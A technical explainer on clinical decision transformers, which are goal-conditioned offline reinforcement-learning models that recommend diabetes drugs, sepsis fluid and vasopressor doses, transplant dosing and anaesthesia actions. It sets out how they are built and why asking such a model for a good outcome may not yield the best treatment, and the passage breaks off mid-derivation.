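# Clinical decision transformers and goal-conditioned treatment recommendation: how they work and whether they can be trusted

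## What does it mean to recommend a treatment for a stated goal?

A clinical decision transformer is a sequence model that learns from past patients' records which treatments tended to come before a given result. A clinician enters the patient's history and the desired result, such as a blood-sugar level or survival, and the model proposes a drug, a combination of drugs or a dose. The name comes from the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method first tested on video games and simulated robots. *Clinical Decision Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to diabetes drugs, and *ClinSDT* (2026) is a recent version for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both are forms of offline reinforcement learning, which learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials on patients.

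### One patient's record

A 56-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes comes to a clinic with an HbA1c of 8.3%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Her doctor prescribes metformin. Three months later her HbA1c is 7.6%, and the doctor adds empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. At the third visit her HbA1c is 6.8%, and the doctor changes nothing. At the fourth visit it is 6.7%.

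The patient is invented, but her course is ordinary. According to *Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of the drug class, the American Diabetes Association recommends an HbA1c below 7.0% for most adults, metformin as the first drug, and a second drug if metformin alone doesn't reach the target in three months. In *Effectiveness and Safety of Fixed‐Dose Combination Metformin and Empagliflozin*, a study of patients in China who took the two drugs together, median HbA1c fell from 8.30% to 6.80% in three months.

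The *state* is the information in her record when the doctor chooses a treatment: her age, HbA1c, other diagnoses and laboratory results, some of which may be missing. The *action* is the treatment the doctor chooses at that visit, which is metformin at the first visit and metformin plus empagliflozin at the second. The *outcome* is what is recorded afterwards, in this case her HbA1c at the next visit. Her states and actions, in order, make up her history, or trajectory.

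A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, from a patient's state and history. The guideline above is a simple policy. The probability of action a in state s is written π(a | s). The *behaviour policy* is the way clinicians chose treatments in the recorded data, which reflects guidelines, habit, cost and what patients were willing to take. Nobody wrote this policy down, so researchers can only infer it from how often each treatment appears. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest treating medical care as a partially observed problem, because the record contains symptoms and test results but doesn't show the disease directly. This is a reason to give a model the whole history rather than just the latest visit.

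### Three ways to learn from the same records

Suppose the clinic's records hold 100 patients much like her at the second visit. Doctors left 70 of them on metformin alone, and 14 of those 70 had an HbA1c below 7.0% three months later. Doctors added a second drug for the other 30, and 18 of them got below 7.0%. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to copy the recorded treatments without reference to a goal. Training maximises the probability of the recorded actions given the states, so a model fitted to these records would give metformin alone a probability of 70% and the second drug 30%. If it always recommends the more likely treatment, it will recommend metformin alone for everyone.

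*Value-based* offline reinforcement learning estimates what each treatment is worth and picks the highest. Here the estimates are 20% (14 of 70) and 60% (18 of 30), and the method recommends the second drug. When several visits lie ahead, the estimate has to take in later results as well. The designer attaches a number, the reward, to each step, for instance 1 whenever the next HbA1c is below 7.0% and 0 otherwise. The value Q(s, a) is then the total reward to expect from giving treatment a in state s and choosing well from then on. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, rests on the relation

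Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all treatments a′) ]

where r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next state and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The algorithm starts from poor estimates and repeatedly corrects each one against the estimate for the following step. In this way it can join good stretches from different patients' histories into a course of treatment that no single patient followed. The trouble lies in taking the highest value. Where records are thin the estimates are noisy, the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and the correction passes the error back to earlier visits. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, deliberately holds down the values of treatments outside the recorded data. The AI Clinician, which learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis from intensive-care records, is a well-known medical example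 of the value-based approach.

*Goal conditioning* starts from the result. Of the 100 patients, 32 got below 7.0%, and 18 of those 32 had received the second drug. Given the goal "below 7.0%", the model therefore gives a 56% probability to adding the drug and 44% to metformin alone. Given the goal "7.0% or above", it gives 82% to metformin alone, because 56 of the 68 patients who ended there had stayed on it. The same model gives both answers, depending on the stated goal. The 56% reflects both how well patients did on the drug and how often doctors prescribed it, so it is not a success rate. Metformin alone still gets 44% largely because so many patients were taking it.

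*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) expresses the various goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned methods as a single training objective. The model maximises log π(a | s, ω), summed over every step of every history, where ω is an outcome that occurred later in that history and can be a future state or an average of future rewards. Without ω, this objective is the same as behaviour cloning.

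### Hindsight labelling

Records seldom state what result a doctor was aiming for, so the training procedure treats the result that followed as if it had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The player learns little about scoring from the shot, but it is a good example of how to hit a net placed further to the right.

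Andrychowicz and colleagues still used value estimates. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped them and imitated the relabelled actions directly, on the principle that any history is a successful demonstration of reaching the states it reached. Every later state can serve as the goal for every earlier action, so the woman's four visits yield six examples. Three come from the first visit, where metformin becomes an example of how to reach 7.6% in one step, 6.8% in two and 6.7% in three. The second visit gives two more and the third gives one.

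A hindsight label correctly records that a treatment came before a result, but it doesn't show that the treatment caused the result. Mistakes about cause are easier to correct with robots than with patients, because robots can act repeatedly and generate new data. In each round of the procedure used by Ghosh and colleagues, the current model acts, the researchers relabel what happened, and they train the next model on it. If a model has learned a false connection, acting on it produces data that can correct the error in the next round. Patient records allow only one round. Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee for that case, but it assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result and that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, and neither assumption holds in a clinic.

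Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, applied the same idea to rewards instead of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the reward an action will bring. Schmidhuber instead gave the network the desired reward as a command, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and trained it to output the actions that had accompanied that reward. By his count, a single run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million training examples.

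### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The resulting model learns to continue a history of decisions, much as a language model learns to continue a text.

The first step is to write each history as a sequence. For every time step t the researchers compute the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end:

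R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

With a reward of 1 each time the next HbA1c is below 7.0%, the woman's three treatment decisions earned 0, 1 and 1. Her returns-to-go are therefore 2, 2 and 1, and her history becomes

2, state 1, metformin, 2, state 2, metformin + empagliflozin, 1, state 3, metformin + empagliflozin

Each item in the sequence is a token, the unit that a transformer processes. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, adds a code for its time step, and processes the last K steps together. Each step has three tokens, so the input contains 3K tokens.

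In the attention step that follows, each position in the sequence receives a weighted average of information from other positions, with larger weights where the contents match. Chen and colleagues used causal attention, which blocks every later position. When the network predicts the drugs for the second visit, it can use the first visit, the state at the second, and the return-to-go of 2, which is its only information about the future. It can't use the 6.8% still to come.

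The network is trained to predict the next action. At each state token, it outputs a probability for every possible action, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. If it gave the recorded drugs a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. For continuous actions, such as an exact dose, the loss is the squared error. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, without estimating the value of any treatment.

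When the model is used on a new patient, the future rewards are not yet known, so the user enters a target return. For a patient with three decisions ahead, a clinician might set the target at 2. The model proposes drugs, and the patient's HbA1c is measured again. If it is still above 7.0%, the reward is 0 and the target stays at 2, but if it is below, the reward is 1 and the target drops to 1. The model then uses the updated target for the next decision.

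Chen and colleagues illustrate how this can improve on the behaviour in the data. They trained a model only on random walks across a small network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. When prompted with the highest returns it predicted were possible, the model generated shortest paths to the goal.

On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. The gap was widest in a game where the player has to pick up a key long before reaching the door it opens. After training on 1,000 random games, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.1%, but cloning only the successful games did almost as well as the Decision Transformer, at 69.9%.

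Later work has turned that last figure into a serious objection. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) discarded the poor histories, cloned the rest with a small ordinary network, and beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine walking and running datasets in which the reward came only at the end. Their network had about half as many parameters, and the Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train. Emmons and colleagues had already matched transformers with a two-layer network on many tasks. So most of the benefit seems to come from the hindsight information, and little from the transformer. There is some evidence against this when data are scarce, because Chen and colleagues found that on small samples of Atari games, cloning the best tenth did far worse than training on everything with return labels.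 Filtering also requires the designer to choose one definition of a good result before training, which is a drawback if each clinician is supposed to be able to state a different one.

Omori and colleagues describe two further weaknesses found in later work. The method fails when outcomes depend heavily on chance, and unlike value-based methods, it cannot stitch together the good parts of mediocre histories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this inability to stitch as the approach's central limitation.

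Choosing the target is also difficult. In several of the tasks Chen and colleagues tried, the return achieved closely followed the return requested. But according to *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers usually found a target that worked by trying several in the live environment, and nobody can test targets on patients that way.

### Why medicine took up the approach

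The simplest reason to use this approach in medicine is that it learns from existing records, and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. Levine and colleagues call ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, potentially "prohibitively dangerous" in health care, and they rule out treating anyone with a partly trained policy. All the methods above that learn from a fixed dataset share this advantage. Training by next-action prediction is also stable and familiar to anyone who has trained a language model.

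Treatment histories are also long and often incomplete. A drug that failed two years ago matters to today's choice, and a transformer can attend to that visit directly. Missing tests are harder for the original design to handle, because a return-to-go needs a reward at every step. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the return-to-go with a single HbA1c goal.

Doctors already treat diabetes towards a target level of glycated haemoglobin, which differs between patients. *Appropriate glycated haemoglobin testing frequency to monitor patients with type 2 diabetes* gives 7% to 8% as a reasonable range for most people, with a stricter goal for some who developed the disease recently and a looser one for frail older adults. A value-based system's reward is fixed before training, so changing the goal usually means retraining the system, whereas a clinician using a goal-conditioned model can change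 the goal in the prompt.

### What the records never show

The woman's HbA1c fell from 7.6% to 6.8% after her doctor added empagliflozin. It might have fallen on metformin alone if she had also started walking to work, but no record contains that result. A patient receives one treatment at each visit, and we never observe the outcomes of the others. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy can do better than the doctors only by departing from what they did, and the data don't show how that patient would then have fared. Comparison with similar patients helps only to the extent that they really are similar, and doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome (the problem of confounding). In a video game, researchers can run the policy and record its score, which is how Chen and colleagues got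 all their results. With patients, the score has to come from the same old records or from a second model trained on them, and Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a policy's good score on historical data is not evidence that it will improve care.

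## How are the clinical versions built and trained?

The clinical decision transformers all learn by the method described above, predicting the treatment a clinician gave from the patient's history and some fact about what happened later. They differ mainly in which fact they use. One model uses the lowest blood-sugar reading still to come, another uses survival together with the next set of organ scores, and a third uses the number of days the patient went on to live. This choice determines what a clinician can ask for and which parts of a record the model can learn from.

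### HbA1c goals for diabetes drugs

Lee and colleagues built the Clinical Decision Transformer from the records of 4,788 people with diabetes who attended a Korean hospital between January 2015 and July 2021. Half of the patients had 13 visits or more. The state at each visit has 32 columns, 14 for age, sex and diagnoses and 18 for laboratory tests. The action is a yes or no for each of 12 drug groups. Nine of these are diabetes treatments, such as metformin and insulin, and the others are for high blood pressure, high blood fats and nerve damage. The action doesn't include doses, so 10 and 80 units of insulin a day are recorded the same way.

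Twelve yes-or-no choices allow 4,096 combinations, but only 441 occurred in the records. Lee and colleagues made each of the 441 a separate class, so the model can recommend only combinations that doctors had prescribed. The drawback is that training treats two combinations that share all but one drug as no more similar than two that share none.

Lee and colleagues constructed the HbA1c goals from later results. Take an invented patient whose HbA1c over seven visits was 8.9%, 8.4%, not measured, 7.5%, 6.6%, 7.4% and 7.0%. The lowest reading after the first visit is the 6.6% at visit 5. The procedure cuts the history just before that visit and places 6.6% in front of visits 1 to 4 as their goal. It then starts again from visit 5. The readings still to come are 7.4% and 7.0%, so visits 5 and 6 form a second piece with the goal 7.0%. The result is two training sequences:

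6.6%, state 1, drugs 1, state 2, drugs 2, state 3, drugs 3, state 4, drugs 4

7.0%, state 5, drugs 5, state 6, drugs 6

The prescription at visit 7 drops out because no reading follows it, and visit 3 can't supply a goal because nobody measured HbA1c that day. In general, for a piece that begins at visit t in a record of T visits, the goal is

y_goal = min(y(t+1), …, y(T))

where y is HbA1c and the minimum skips missing readings.

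This form of hindsight labelling produces six examples from the seven visits, each a prescription to predict with a single goal, whereas the method of Ghosh and colleagues would produce 19. All the prescriptions in a piece share one goal, however many visits away it is. For example, the drugs at visits 1 and 4 are both labelled 6.6%, a reading taken at visit 5. The model's input doesn't include the number of visits to the goal, so a doctor who asks for 6.6% can't set a deadline for reaching it.

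Taking the minimum also tends to understate a patient's usual HbA1c, because readings vary a little from test to test. Patients with long records have more chances of a low reading. The invented patient's HbA1c went back up to 7.4% at the next visit, but this doesn't change the label on the first four prescriptions.

Cutting the record also discards history. The second sequence starts at visit 5 and omits the first four, so the model can't learn from it that a drug had already failed at visit 2. Half of the sequences contain three visits or fewer, which removes much of the advantage that transformers are supposed to have with long histories.

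Relabelling also hides when a treatment missed the doctor's original aim. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this as the central limitation of goal-conditioned imitation and adds a training signal for the goal the learner missed. That signal requires the original goal, which most patient records don't contain.

With the sequences prepared, training maximises

L(θ) = Σ log P_θ(a_t | y_goal, h_(1:t−1), s_t)

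where the sum runs over the visits in a piece, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, a_t is the recorded drug combination, s_t is the current state and h is the earlier part of the piece.

Lee and colleagues divided HbA1c from 4.0% to just under 18.0% into steps of 0.1 points and gave each of the 140 possible goals its own learned code. The codes start out unrelated, so the network has to learn from examples that 6.6% lies between 6.5% and 6.7%. Slicing the patients' data produced 9,406 pieces according to the paper's main text and 9,046 according to its appendix. That is only about 65 per goal on average, and there must be far fewer at the extremes. Lee and colleagues then split the pieces into 80% for training and 10% each for tuning and testing, apparently without regard to which patient they came from. If so, some patients contributed to both training and testing.

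### Missing tests and the attention mask

On average, 44% of the values in a laboratory column were missing, but the share varied widely. Glucose was missing in under 3% of cases and HbA1c itself in 37%, while four of the 18 columns were more than 98% empty. A common remedy is to fill each gap with an estimate before training, but this loses information because doctors order tests for a reason. A missing kidney test, for example, may mean that nobody suspected kidney disease.

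Lee and colleagues instead gave each laboratory test its own learned code for "not measured". Each column of the state becomes a separate token containing the column's identity and either its value or the code for a missing one. A visit therefore takes up 33 tokens, 32 for the state and one for the drugs, whereas the original Decision Transformer used three tokens per step.

Splitting the state in this way causes a problem with causal attention, which prevents each position from using later ones. If glucose came before HbA1c in the column order, the network could use glucose when processing HbA1c but not the reverse, even though the order is meaningless. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the mask, which controls which positions can share information. Their admission-wise mask lets all state tokens from the same visit use information from one another, but hides later visits and the prescription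 to be predicted. Removing it reduced accuracy slightly for single-visit inputs and did not reduce it for longer ones.

All the tokens from one visit share a code for that visit's place in the sequence. The code gives the order of visits but not their dates, so apart from the patient's age, nothing in the input distinguishes a gap of three weeks from a gap of a year.

The clinician can specify a range instead of a single number. For the range 4.0% to 5.6%, which the American Diabetes Association considers normal, the researchers ran the model once for each of the 17 goals and chose the drug combination with the highest probability in any run. The goal that produces the highest probability may not be the one that suits the patient best.

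### Survival and organ scores in sepsis

Sepsis treatment in intensive care has no single target like HbA1c, and survival, the most important outcome, may not be known until days after the decisions that affected it. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving the model both a long-term and a short-term target.

Rahman and colleagues trained their Medical Decision Transformer on 19,633 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, with at most 20 steps, or 80 hours, per patient. The state contains 43 values, including heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and laboratory results. They averaged repeated readings within each step and filled gaps with values from similar records, so their model, unlike the one for diabetes, can't learn from which tests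 were missing.

The model chooses doses of intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Rahman and colleagues sorted the recorded doses of each into five levels, which gives 25 possible combinations. The model does not choose antibiotics, although they treat the infection that causes sepsis.

For the long-term target, the reward is zero until the final step, when it is +1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died. The return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, is therefore the same at every step and acts as a label for the whole stay. The 91% of patients who survived all have the same label, whatever doses their doctors chose. When using the model, the researchers always set the return-to-go to +1, so a clinician has nothing to adjust.

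The short-term target comes from SAPS-II, a severity score for intensive-care patients in which higher means sicker. Rahman and colleagues split it into seven parts. Six belong to organ systems: the heart and circulation, lungs, nervous system, kidneys, liver and blood. The seventh covers temperature, potassium and sodium. They write the set of seven scores as k_t, and the model learns

P(a_t | s_≤t, r_≤t, k_≤t, a_<t)

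which is the probability of each dose pair given the states, survival labels and short-term targets up to now and the doses given before now.

During training, k_t is the set of scores the patient had at the next step. Suppose a patient's circulation score is 5 at 8 a.m., the doctor raises the vasopressor dose, and the score is 0 at noon. The 8 a.m. dose becomes an example of how to bring the score to 0 within four hours. This is hindsight labelling over a much shorter period than in the diabetes model, so the result is more likely to be related to the dose. The improvement could still have come from fluids given at 4 a.m. or from an antibiotic that the model does not control.

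In use, the noon scores aren't known at 8 a.m., so someone has to enter the desired scores instead, and repeat this every four hours. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these targets is hard because specialists haven't agreed on ideal ones for sepsis. In their tests, they lowered the targets by a constant amount at each step.

When they varied the targets by organ system, those for the liver and the blood had the most favourable effect. This is curious because the liver score depends only on bilirubin and the blood score only on the white-cell count, and doctors don't give fluids or vasopressors to correct either. A low target for these systems may lead the model to imitate the treatment of patients who were already recovering.

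Rahman and colleagues trained a second transformer, the state predictor, to estimate the patient's next state from past states and doses. It replaces the patient in simulations. After the policy recommends a dose, the predictor estimates the patient's state four hours later, and the policy then recommends the next dose.

### Deciding when the patient should return

Some treatment decisions include a date. After a kidney transplant, a doctor chooses a dose of tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the immune system from attacking the new organ, and also decides whether to see the patient again in a few days or in a year. Neither the diabetes model nor the sepsis model can make the second choice. Zhang, Mei and Xu (2023), in *Continuous-Time Decision Transformer for Healthcare Applications*, added it by writing each visit as four tokens:

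return-to-go, measurements, treatment, time to next visit

The model predicts the treatment first, then uses it to predict the interval. This order lets the network learn, for example, that a doctor may check on a patient sooner after changing a dose. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the usual step numbers with a code computed from the time of each visit, so that the model can distinguish visits a week apart from visits a year apart.

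For the transplant patients, the reward is the time the patient survives between one visit and the next, so the return-to-go is the remaining survival time. If the clinician enters a target of 3,000 days and the patient is alive at the next visit 60 days later, the target becomes 2,940 days. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the initial target to the highest return in the training data.

The network predicts a single dose and a single interval, and training reduces the squared difference between these and the recorded values. Squared error favours the average, so if half the doctors gave a low dose in the same situation and half gave a high one, the best prediction by this measure is a dose in between, which perhaps nobody gave.

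All the patients were simulated. For the transplant model, Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 artificial histories designed to resemble a French transplant database whose records are private. Half came from a fairly consistent dosing policy and half from a noisier one with a slight bias. In a second application, to HIV, the model decides whether to give each of two drugs and schedules the next visit. The researchers generated 1,000 histories for this application, 800 of them with random treatment. The HIV reward rises with the strength of the immune response and falls with the amount of virus and with each drug in use.

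The simulators affected the training as well as the data. The researchers regularly tested the partly trained model on 100 simulated courses of treatment and used the scores to decide when to stop training. A hospital can't do this with real patients. Zhang and colleagues write that the simulations are "in no way an accurate surrogate for the actual medical problems".

### Written descriptions and a second training stage

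*ClinSDT*, from the proceedings of a November 2026 conference, also covers sepsis and uses the same four-hour steps and 25 dose pairs as the Medical Decision Transformer. It uses 18,578 histories from MIMIC-III and 74,829 from the newer MIMIC-IV, and trains and tests on each database separately.

The goal is different because the reward at each step is the fall in the SAPS-II score since the step before. If a patient's score goes from 80 to 76, 78 and 70, the rewards are 4, −2 and 8. They add up to 10, the first score minus the last. The developers discount each later reward by a further 1%, which brings the total to 9.86, and divide by 10 before giving it to the network. The calculation doesn't include survival, so a patient who improved by ten points and then died has the same return as one who improved as much and went home, if their scores followed the same course.

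The scale of the goal also depends on the database. Among the test patients with long enough records, the average starting score was 81.8 in MIMIC-III and 53.5 in MIMIC-IV. A gap that wide may reflect how the scores were calculated as well as how sick the patients were, so a target that suits one database may not suit the other.

The main addition is three short text descriptions of the patient, which fixed rules generate from their measurements at every step. They cover the overall condition ("severe sepsis with cardiovascular and renal involvement"), the response to the last treatment, and the current risks. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, converts each description into a list of 896 numbers. These lists go into the decision transformer as three extra tokens, alongside the return-to-go, the state and the action. The developers don't train the language model any further, and it doesn't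 recommend treatments.

Since the rules work from the patient's own record, the descriptions contain no new observations. They add a clinician's way of grouping the numbers, for instance by sorting a range of readings under "high acuity". A language model may not be needed for this, because a plain code for each category would carry the same information.

Training has two stages. In the first, the decision transformer learns to predict the recorded doses in the usual way. At the same time, a separate network, the forecaster, learns to predict the next state and the change in SAPS-II from the current state and dose. The second stage uses the forecaster to replace some of the recorded answers:

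1. For each recorded decision, the procedure lists the dose pairs within two levels of the recorded one, and adds the pair that the current policy would choose.
2. The forecaster makes ten slightly different predictions for each pair, and the procedure discards pairs for which the uncertainty is too high.
3. From the rest, it selects the pair with the lowest predicted change in SAPS-II.
4. If that prediction is better than the one for the recorded dose, the policy trains on the selected pair as the correct answer.

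If the forecaster predicts that the recorded dose will lower the score by 1 point and that a higher vasopressor dose will lower it by 3, the higher dose becomes the training answer, even though this patient never received it. The search extends two levels in every direction, and each drug has only five levels, so it covers all 25 dose pairs from the middle of the grid and nine from a corner. The developers call the search local and conservative, but with a range this wide, its caution depends mostly on the uncertainty limit.

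This second stage moves *ClinSDT* away from pure goal conditioning. It drops the term for imitating the recorded doses, so the finished policy reflects partly what clinicians did before good results and partly which doses the forecaster predicts will lower the next score. The forecaster uses only the current state and dose, not the earlier history, and dose selection is based only on the predicted next score.

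The inputs also change between training and use. In the second stage of training, the descriptions of treatment response and risk refer to the predicted result of the selected dose, but at the bedside they can refer only to what has already happened.

The developers also kept the starting target fixed, whereas usually each reward reduces the amount still to be achieved. In their tests, they set the target to the improvement that the simulated patient went on to have, according to that patient's record. A doctor with a new patient would have to choose the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a low target may lead a decision transformer to imitate mediocre histories, and that a high one may take it outside the range of its data.

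### Anaesthesia during orthopaedic surgery

*Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to decisions that can't wait four hours. Its system, Ortho PeriFT, is designed to suggest changes to fluids, vasopressors and the depth of anaesthesia during an operation. It combines one- to two-second windows of blood-pressure waveforms with less frequent vital-sign readings, drug records, clinical notes and, where available, features from X-rays or knee scans.

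Training proceeds in three phases. The network first learns from unlabelled recordings by filling in hidden segments and by matching different signals from the same moment. It then learns to predict complications, including low blood pressure, nausea and severe pain. Only in the last phase does it learn to recommend treatment, with the loss

L_rec = L_DT + λ × D_KL(π ‖ π_beh)

L_DT is the ordinary decision transformer loss, which already trains the model to predict what clinicians did. The extra term measures how far the policy π departs from π_beh, an estimate of the clinicians' behaviour policy, averaged over the recorded states. It pulls the model further towards clinicians' usual practice, whatever goal the user enters. The larger λ is, the less the goal can change the recommendation.

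Another rule sets the probability of any action above the dose or rate limits to zero and rescales the rest. If three actions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the last one exceeds a limit, the others rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The system can also withhold a recommendation when its predictions are too uncertain.

The operating-room data come from three public collections: VitalDB (6,388 cases), INSPIRE (about 130,000 operations) and MOVER (83,468). Mao and colleagues used only the adult orthopaedic cases but don't report how many there were. For the first phase, they also used intensive-care records from three other databases.

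The paper never defines the reward behind the policy's return-to-go, which is the most important detail for a goal-conditioned model, and it doesn't list the available actions. The results suggest that the target concerns low blood pressure, which the paper measures by both depth and duration, so ten minutes at 5 mmHg below the threshold count as 50. Without the reward's definition, a clinician can't tell what a higher or lower target means.

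### Goals compared

Some medical systems use a transformer without a goal prompt. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Liu, 2026) uses one to choose ventilator settings, but trains it with conservative Q-learning, the value-based method described earlier. *ClinSDT* cites two other systems from 2026 that modify offline reinforcement learning. MORE-CLEAR adds clinical notes to the measurements, and medR uses a language model to design the reward.

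None of the clinical models above lets a doctor state what to avoid. This is a serious omission in diabetes, because insulin and some other drugs can push blood sugar dangerously low, and a request for a low HbA1c doesn't tell the model to avoid this. *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* (2025) describes a decision transformer whose prompt contains both a goal and regions to avoid. A clinical version would need records of the harms, but the diabetes dataset has no column for episodes of low blood sugar.

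| Model | Goal | Time step | Treatments | Data | What the goal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Decision Transformer (2023) | Lowest later HbA1c, in steps of 0.1 points | One visit, at any interval | 441 combinations of 12 drug groups, without doses | 4,788 patients at a Korean hospital | Low blood sugar, weight, heart and kidney disease, and the date by which to reach the goal |
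| Continuous-Time Decision Transformer (2023), kidney transplant | Remaining survival time | Chosen by the model | Tacrolimus dose and time to next visit | 4,000 simulated patients | Side effects, quality of life and the burden of visits |
| Continuous-Time Decision Transformer (2023), HIV | Weighted total of immune response, virus and drug use | Chosen by the model | Four combinations of two drugs, and time to next visit | 1,000 simulated histories | Survival and drug resistance |
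| Medical Decision Transformer (2024) | Survival, plus seven SAPS-II part-scores at the next step | 4 hours | 25 pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses | 19,633 patients in MIMIC-III | Lasting disability, and non-fatal harm that appears after the next step |
| Ortho PeriFT (2026) | Return-to-go with an undefined reward, apparently related to low blood pressure | Not stated for recommendations | Changes to fluids, vasopressors and anaesthetic depth, without a list of levels | Orthopaedic cases from VitalDB, INSPIRE and MOVER | Unclear without the reward |
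| ClinSDT (2026) | Total fall in SAPS-II | 4 hours | 25 pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses | 18,578 histories in MIMIC-III and 74,829 in MIMIC-IV | Survival and lasting disability |

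## Does asking for a good outcome yield a good treatment?

A clinician who enters a goal wants the treatment most likely to achieve it. A goal-conditioned model bases its recommendation partly on how often doctors prescribed each treatment, so it may recommend a different one.

### How a goal changes the probabilities

Suppose the records were unlimited and the network fitted them perfectly. For a patient in state s and a goal g, its probability for treatment a would equal the share of patients who received a, among all those in state s who later reached g. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, splits this share into parts:

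P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is the behaviour policy, the probability that clinicians gave treatment a in state s. P(g | s, a) is the proportion of patients in that state who reached the goal after receiving a, and P(g | s) is the proportion who reached it overall. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule for a goal that is a total reward. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same rule for several goals at once and for continuous goals, where probability densities replace probabilities.

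When asked for a good outcome, the model therefore recommends a treatment with a probability equal to the clinicians' probability of choosing it, multiplied by the treatment's success rate and divided by the average success rate. For the second drug in the earlier example of 100 patients, this gives 30% × 60/32, or 56%, which matches the count.

No success rate can exceed 100%, so the multiplier can't exceed 1 / P(g | s). If most patients reach the goal anyway, asking for it changes little. In the sepsis records used for the Medical Decision Transformer, 91% of patients survived. For a patient with an average chance of survival, asking for survival can multiply the probability of a dose by at most 1.10, so a dose that clinicians chose 20% of the time can rise only to 22%. For a sicker patient with a 50% chance of survival, the multiplier can reach 2. The model's short-term organ-score targets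 can shift the probabilities further.

**Example 1.** Doctors give drugs A and B equally often to similar patients. Drug A reaches the goal 60% of the time and drug B 40%, so the overall success rate is 50%. Given the goal, the model assigns A a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 60%, and B 40%. If patients receive the drugs in those proportions, the success rate is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

Giving everyone drug A would achieve 60%. The model has identified the better drug but captured only two of the ten points available.

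One response is to repeat the process, treating the new policy as the behaviour policy and conditioning on success again. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves under fairly mild assumptions that this converges to the best policy that uses only treatments already given in each state. In Example 1, the success rate is 52% after one round, 53.8% after two and 55.4% after three, and it takes eight rounds to pass 59%. Each round needs the success rate of each treatment under the updated policy. With a single decision, these rates stay the same from round to round, but over several visits, the success rate of today's drug depends on what the new policy would prescribe later. Researchers would then have to treat new patients with each version of the policy or estimate the results. The clinical models stop after one round.

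### Lucky outcomes

Example 1 shows that conditioning can be slow to improve on what doctors do. A more serious criticism is that it can favour treatments whose good results came from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with three actions that appear equally often in the training data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that its average reward is −2.5. The third is also a gamble and never gives exactly 1.

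If a user asks for a return of 1, a perfectly trained model chooses the safe action two-thirds of the time and a gamble that loses on average one-third of the time. The average return is −0.17, although the safe action alone would give 1. More data wouldn't help, because the records labelled with a return of 1 include the gamble only when it paid off.

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the trained policy reaches it every time. They also prove that a goal must meet one condition for this to happen. Once we know a patient's history and treatments, learning that the patient later reached the goal must not change the probabilities of what happened along the way. Goals in deterministic games meet this condition, but an HbA1c below 7.0% doesn't, since one of two similar patients on the same drug can reach it while the other doesn't.

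No doctor could meet the theorem's standard either. In Example 1, even the best policy fails for 40% of patients. The theorem shows that a clinician can't count on the outcome requested in the prompt, but the recommended treatment may still be a good one.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues address that question more directly by asking how far the model's average return can fall short of the requested one. They make three assumptions:

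- At least a share α of the recorded histories from every starting state achieved the requested return.
- At each step, the probability that an action has anything other than its usual result is at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward received.

With H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the average shortfall is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

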